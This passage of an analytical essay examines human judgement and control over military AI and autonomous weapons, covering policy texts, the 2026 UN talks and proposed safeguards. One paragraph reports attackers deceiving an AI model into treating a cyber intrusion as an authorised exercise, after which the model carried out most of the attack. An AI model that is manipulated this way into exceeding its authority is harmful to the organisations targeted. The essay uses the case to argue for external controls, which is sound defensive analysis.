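Representation and inference are the more useful measures before a battle, because a staff can test them in an exercise. Judging adaptation and the quality of the final decision depends on results, and Pfaff admits that a full assessment is possible only afterwards. His approach therefore still relies partly on a track record, which he distrusts, although this record covers the whole headquarters and not just the software.

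He also wants "cognitive resonance", meaning that the system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. This is a risky standard. Most of the major's colleagues in Afghanistan expected the governor to be disloyal, and software that matched their expectation would have scored very well. A better measure would be whether the software finds evidence that changes a commander's mind for good reasons.

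### Is this too much to ask?

Reasoning of this kind takes time and knowledge. A reviewer with only half a minute for each plan can't draw up a table of rival explanations, and a junior officer may never think of a decoy radar.

Pfaff replies that commanders don't need to understand everything inside the software. They already use tools they can't fully explain, and trust them because others have calibrated them and colleagues check the results. The staff can also save time by asking which single fact would change the answer if it were wrong. In the valley, that fact concerns the radar, so one drone flight would help more than an hour rereading all the evidence. Software could find such facts automatically.

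The objection still holds for very fast decisions, and accountability becomes harder. When many people and programs together form an understanding of the battle, it is unclear what any one commander knew. Pfaff warns that if armies punish commanders for everything they should have known, commanders may avoid software they can't fully understand. Pfaff also warns that excusing whatever the software obscured will excuse human failures too. One compromise would be to hold commanders responsible for the checks they could have made in the time they had, which at Minab would include an internet search.

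### Time, reversibility and communications

None of these approaches suits every decision. Annett and Giordano suggest adjusting a machine's autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. This is reasonable, but the two criteria conflict when a decision is both risky and urgent, as when a radar track might be a missile or a friendly aircraft.

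A rough calculation helps to show what is at stake. A human review is worth the delay if

> *p* × *c* × *H* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer would catch the mistake, *H* is the harm from acting on it and *D* is the expected harm from waiting. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, the review prevents one mistake in every 100 cases. It is worthwhile if a mistake is more than 100 times as bad as the delay.

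Reversibility matters because a mistake does less harm if someone can undo it. A bad detour delays the ambulance by a few minutes, about as long as waiting for permission would, so the ambulance should reroute without asking. A strike on the wrong building kills people, while waiting another day to hit a building that has been on a target list for years usually does little harm. Waiting is riskier when communications are lost, because nobody knows how long the wait will be. The reviewer's chance of catching a mistake matters as much as the time available, and that chance may be close to zero if the reviewer has no independent source of information.

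Commanders can't really put lives and minutes on one scale, and they will seldom know these probabilities. But the comparison suggests different roles for people in different cases:

| Decision | Time | Can anyone undo a mistake? | Radio link | Sensible human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a scout drone | Minutes | Usually | Unreliable | State the intent and let it choose |
| Taking a wounded soldier to hospital | Minutes | Partly | May fail | State the intent and allow it to exceed some limits |
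| Defending against a missile salvo | Seconds | No | Good | Set strict limits in advance and supervise changes of mode |
| Firing on tanks after losing contact | Minutes | No | Cut | Forbid it, unless a directive covers that exact case |
| Striking a building on a target list | Days or weeks | No | Good | Reason about the evidence, using independent sources |

Holding fire is also risky, because if tanks come down the forest track while the link is down, the vehicles will let them through to the bridge. The battalion commander could sign a directive the night before that allows fire on tanks on that track until the brigade has crossed. To do this responsibly, the commander would have to find out whether refugees were using the track and how often the software mistook a tractor for a tank. This combines the three approaches, because the staff reason about the case in advance, the directive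 sets the limits, and the captain supervises for as long as the link works.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

All of these proposals assume that people direct machines. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect the reverse to become common. The defence writer Paul Scharre had popularised the term "centaur" for a team in which a person directs the machine, after the mythical creature with a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke use "minotaur", after the creature with a bull's head and a human body, for teams of people under the control, supervision or command of AI.

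Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, asked future officers about teams of people and machines. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people directed the machines than in one where a machine directed the people. This contrasts with researchers' frequent assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in war.

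This is useful evidence about what soldiers will accept, but it can't show which kind of team fights better. Soldiers also deploy when ordered to, whatever they say in a survey. Cadets are training to give orders, so they may particularly dislike the idea of a machine doing it, while soldiers who expect to take orders might mind less. Attitudes may also depend on the details of the technology. Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a separate experiment with service members, in which Lushenko varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced technologies to see which affected people's willingness to work with them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) extends this research to strategic decisions.

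A minotaur team can form without a formal order that puts a machine in charge. A pilot whose target, weapon and route all came from the top of a software ranking is already largely following a machine's directions, even if a colonel approved each one. Nichols mentions a more formal arrangement, suggested by a British officer, in which a robot would be promoted to corporal with people under its command. A soldier who gets a strange order from a sergeant can ask what it is for, and can refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. An army that lets software direct soldiers should preserve both options by having the software show the purpose of each instruction and by naming an officer the soldier can contact.

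## What do doctrine and policy ask of human judgement?

Most of the main rules that governments and alliances have written for autonomous weapons call for human judgement that is "appropriate" to the circumstances. They do not require a person to approve each attack. Officers, lawyers and engineers then have to work out what the person must know, how much time that takes, and how to check whether the person has understood it.

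### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its central rule is that developers must design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator who decides where and against what a weapon may fire, and then switches it on, can comply without approving individual shots.

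Other clauses require the weapon to complete an attack within the period and area the commander intended, or else to stop or get more input from the operator. A trained operator has to be able to understand its controls. Developers have to test it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and the services have to certify that its operators have been trained.

Senior officials also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt. The exemption is understandable because these weapons must fire quickly to be useful, but it covers the kind of task in which Patriot crews had the least time to think.

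The directive was still American policy in the summer of 2026. That summer, Burak Oktenli complained in a commentary for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that it sets a requirement without providing a mechanism. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

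In June, President Trump told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A Senate panel, by contrast, approved rules for military AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### Allies, China and the United Nations

The U.S. Army's 2019 command manual is about human subordinates, so it has no rule for approving a machine's actions. Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers machines and requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. Under the policy, the relevant people should also have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its output.

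Hepworth and colleagues explain that Australian doctrine makes commanders responsible for ensuring that everyone in their organisation understands the problem they have to solve. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, argues that this doctrine supports keeping a human in the loop as the final decision-maker. In one of Visser's hypothetical cases, two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on their way to a strike. They check their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and decide to go ahead. After release, the missiles adjust their own approach and aim point. So even a policy that keeps a human in the loop leaves some choices to the machine, which the pilots have to foresee before they fire.

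NATO has adopted mission command as its overall philosophy of command, although Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western forces practise it quite differently. In its 2021 principles for AI, the alliance calls for understandable systems, appropriate interaction between people and machines, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

China told the UN talks in 2022 that acceptable autonomous weapons must always remain under human control, and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. But it defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly. The ban it supported in 2018 would have covered only weapons that, among other things, were impossible to stop and could learn beyond what people expected of them. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would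 not meet them.

Chinese military authors write more ambitiously about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports command as well as weapons. Some of this interest may come from doubts about their own officers. Dennis Blasko, a retired American officer who studies the Chinese army, has described a slogan in its press, the "five incapables", which accuses some commanders of being unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. An army with these worries could see decision-support software as a remedy, but an officer who can't judge a situation or deal with surprises will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong.

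The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For several years, its group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapons systems") discussed "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a draft from December 2025, lists ways to achieve it:

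- A human assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and engage targets.
- The users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- The weapon can't significantly change its mission without human intervention.
- Someone can deactivate it in a timely manner, or it can deactivate or destroy itself.

Under the draft, states should also test weapons in realistic simulations, provide understandable interfaces, train users in a weapon's limits, and prevent automation bias as far as possible.

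### Four questions about each text

| | Must a person approve each attack? | What must the person know? | How much time must there be? | Who tests whether the person understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Directive 3000.09** | No | How the weapon works and what it is doing | No minimum | The services certify training |
| **U.S. Army manual** | No rule for machines | The intent of commanders up to two levels above | No minimum | The commander |
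| **British policy** | No | The system and its output, to an appropriate degree | Depends on the context | Not specified |
| **Australian doctrine** | No rule for machines | The problem and the commander's intent | No minimum | The commander |
| **NATO principles** | No | Enough to understand the system | Not specified | Not specified |
| **China's 2022 paper** | No | Not specified | Enough to suspend the weapon at any time | Not specified |
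| **UN draft, December 2025** | No | The weapon's capabilities, limits and likely effects | Enough for "timely" deactivation, unless the weapon deactivates itself | States train users and test the weapon |

Much of the difference comes from each text's purpose. The Army and Australian texts are about running an organisation of people, so a commander has to make sure subordinates understand. The others are mainly about machines, and they cover testing the weapon more closely than testing its user. Even the directive's certificate shows only that an operator completed a course.

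None of the texts sets a minimum time. A fixed number would be hard to defend, because ten seconds is plenty for stopping a slow vehicle but far too long against some missiles. Without a number, though, an army can describe almost any interval as appropriate. A reasonable compromise would be for each weapon's testers to measure how long trained crews need to spot and stop a wrong engagement, and to forbid uses that allow less time unless commanders have set the limits beforehand.

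### Why the order of the words mattered

At the experts' final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Delegates argued about the word order because it affects whether someone has to stay in control after launching a weapon. The United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records their reasons.

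Israel objected that the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control of the weapon. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operating limits, plan the mission and decide whether to activate it. Britain also supported the new order, arguing that human control is only one of the controls a weapon may need. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but were willing to accept the new one.

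Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It gave the example of air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and a person probably couldn't intervene meaningfully. This is a good argument against requiring intervention for every weapon, but it does not justify dropping the requirement for slower ones, such as the armed vehicles on Hill 210, whose captain might have several minutes to act.

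The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a position between these two. It told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement merely remote or procedural.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were compulsory. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations, while the ICRC insisted that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied. Under Canada's reading, an army could rely on a strict limit on area without also limiting duration.

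Turkey joined the consensus but, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day, denied that the phrase creates a new legal standard or requires constant direct control. Two years of drafting had moved away from that reading. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had taken the phrase out of the section on existing law and put it in the one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Countries can therefore agree on the words and still disagree about whether they have to do anything new, a possibility reflected in the subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?"

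### Which machines do the rules cover?

The definition matters as much as the standard, because the requirement for control doesn't apply to a weapon outside the definition. On the last day, the chair explained that the test is what a weapon can do rather than what its designers built it to do. If people choose a particular formation, they have selected the targets themselves, but if they specify only a class of targets and the machine decides which objects belong to it, the weapon counts as autonomous.

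In the river example, a weapon that can carry out the order "fire at any tank on the north road" would count as autonomous. A weapon that can attack only the column the captain has picked out does not appear to count, even if it steers itself and times its own shots.

Software that recommends a target but leaves the attack to people is also outside the definition, so the rules on human judgement would not have applied to Maven before the strike on Minab. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026). A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave a force free to approve 1,000 recommendations a day with very little checking, though the ordinary laws of war would still apply.

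The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A tank's status changes much less easily than that of a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one when they get off. The person who sets the weapon's limits therefore has less to foresee.

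### The outcome in November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report understated the progress states had made but was enough to start negotiating a treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China welcomed the report and supported further work on rules.

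The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers, which could block a mandate because the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should bind them.

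For at least two years, armies will mostly apply national policies and the existing laws of war. A common vocabulary may still influence how they write those policies and what they demand from manufacturers. But the word "appropriate" is too vague to guide the design of a console, so a manufacturer would need a government to specify what the operator must be able to see and do.

### What the rules assume about people

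Several of the texts rely on someone switching off a weapon that goes wrong, which assumes that the person will notice. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with simulated aircraft, failing to notice a problem caused most of the delay. Suppose one of the captain's vehicles heads for the farm at 20 km/h. If the display is 30 seconds out of date, and the captain needs 20 seconds to spot the mistake and 10 to stop the vehicle, it will travel about 330 metres before stopping, so whether the captain's response is "timely" depends on how far away the farm is.

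The UN draft partly avoids this problem by allowing a weapon to deactivate itself. Its limits on area, duration and engagements also keep working when nobody is paying attention. Suppose the vehicles' software mistakes tractors for tanks. A limit of three engagements would stop the attack after three tractors at most, and the captain would have to look before it could continue. Without a limit, the vehicles might attack every tractor on the road. During the final session, the chair's proposals left out the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC was among those who wanted it back. They had a strong case, because a limit on area or time does not stop a machine from repeating a mistake.

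Another assumption is that people understand what they have learned. The directive and the UN draft both rely on training to teach users a weapon's limits. Yet the company commanders in Shattuck's study often misjudged what their commander wanted, even after discussing their orders with him. Weapon crews might do better because a machine's limits can be more definite than a commander's wishes, but an army would have to test the crews to find out.

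"Context-appropriate" judgement also requires someone to identify the context correctly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed they were under attack, so they would have misjudged the context with complete confidence. Britain told the UN meeting that the law requires people to judge an attack's expected effects, and Singapore pointed out that this does not require perfect prediction. This standard is fair to soldiers who make reasonable mistakes, but it gives their commanders more reason to check before a battle whether the displayed information is good enough to support a reasonable judgement.

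### Can the machine enforce a commander's limits?

Oktenli proposes filling the gap left by the missing mechanism by building limits on authority into the system. A component outside the AI and beyond its control would check every proposed action before the machine could carry it out. It would then let the machine act, pass the decision to a person, hold the action or abort it.

The component has to be separate because an enemy can deceive an AI model about what it is allowed to do. Oktenli cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers tricked a model into treating their operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of an intrusion against roughly 30 organisations. The same deception could have bypassed a rule inside the model.

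At the river, the component could let a drone change position freely but hold any request to fire until the captain approved it. If the captain did not answer in time, the drone would abort, whereas Patriot in automatic mode fires unless its operator intervenes. Oktenli also wants more human involvement for more serious actions, so the machine would not need a single setting for everything it does.

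Defaulting to inaction would be dangerous against a ballistic missile, so the commander would have to authorise some responses beforehand, as in Devitt's directives. The component would then enforce that earlier decision instead of obtaining a new one.

Oktenli also warns that a series of harmless actions can add up to serious harm. This problem is harder to solve. Each of the captain's vehicles might make a small, permitted move to get a better view, until none covered the north road. No single move would be serious enough to need approval, so the component would also have to check whether the group could still protect the bridge. That takes some understanding of the commander's purpose, which is what made the order hard to translate.

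Critics can object that such schemes move judgement from commanders to designers. Someone has to decide which actions are serious, how long to wait for an answer and which buildings count as protected. If the list of protected buildings had come from the same out-of-date database as the targets, the component would have allowed the strike on Minab.

But designers already make many of these choices, often where a commander can't see them. A separate component could at least put them in one list for the commander to question and sign. Israel's argument at the UN, that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, is more convincing if the commander has examined that design.

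### What a log can prove

Oktenli wants people to be able to prove afterwards what a machine did. A log could record what the machine proposed, which limit applied, what the operator saw and how long the operator took to answer. Such a log would help investigators, and under the UN draft, states should have effective ways to investigate incidents.

The pattern of decisions in a log can suggest whether an operator is still checking requests, although the log can't record what the operator understood. Suppose testers estimate that 5% of a machine's requests to fire are mistaken, and a careful operator catches half of those. Out of 200 requests, the operator should reject about five, and the chance of rejecting none is only about 0.6%. If the log shows 200 approvals, the machine may be much better than its testers thought, or the operator may have stopped checking. Instructors could find out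 which by adding some deliberately faulty requests during an exercise.

Logs also give operators an incentive to look careful. An operator who knows that investigators will check response times can wait 30 seconds and then approve without thinking. Rejections of planted mistakes are harder to fake, so they measure care better than response time alone.

### Changes in training and staff roles

Armies have begun to change jobs as well as equipment. In December 2025 the U.S. Army created a career field for officers who specialise in AI and machine learning. They could explain a tool's weaknesses to a commander, but they could also become the only people in a headquarters who understand it, and the commander would then depend on their judgement as well as the tool's output.

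The Pentagon may also create a separate command for autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and a memo two months later set near-term deadlines for establishing it, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command could set common standards for operators across the services, but it would still have to prepare ordinary infantry and naval commanders, who will be responsible for these machines in battle.

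*A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) proposes separate roles for commanders, staffs and AI at each stage of the U.S. Army's planning process. Clear roles could keep people from each assuming that someone else has checked the software's output. An army could test the proposal by giving two staffs the same software and the same planted errors, assigning roles in only one staff, and comparing how many errors each catches.

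There is much less evidence that new training improves judgement. Neither Hawley's account of Patriot training nor the comparison of West Point cadets with civilians shows that it does. Visser recommends repeated exercises and clear indicators of a machine's confidence, but supports them with hypothetical cases rather than trials.

The missing test can be simple. Instructors can pause an exercise without warning, hide the displays and ask what the machine is allowed to do next. Before the second Patriot shootdown, a useful question for the tactical director would have been "What will happen if the launchers become ready?"

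A crew that misunderstands its system's mode 10% of the time has a 41% chance of getting at least one of five surprise questions wrong, and a 96% chance if asked 30. Instructors would therefore need to ask far more than one or two questions, spread them over many exercises, and repeat them after each major software update.
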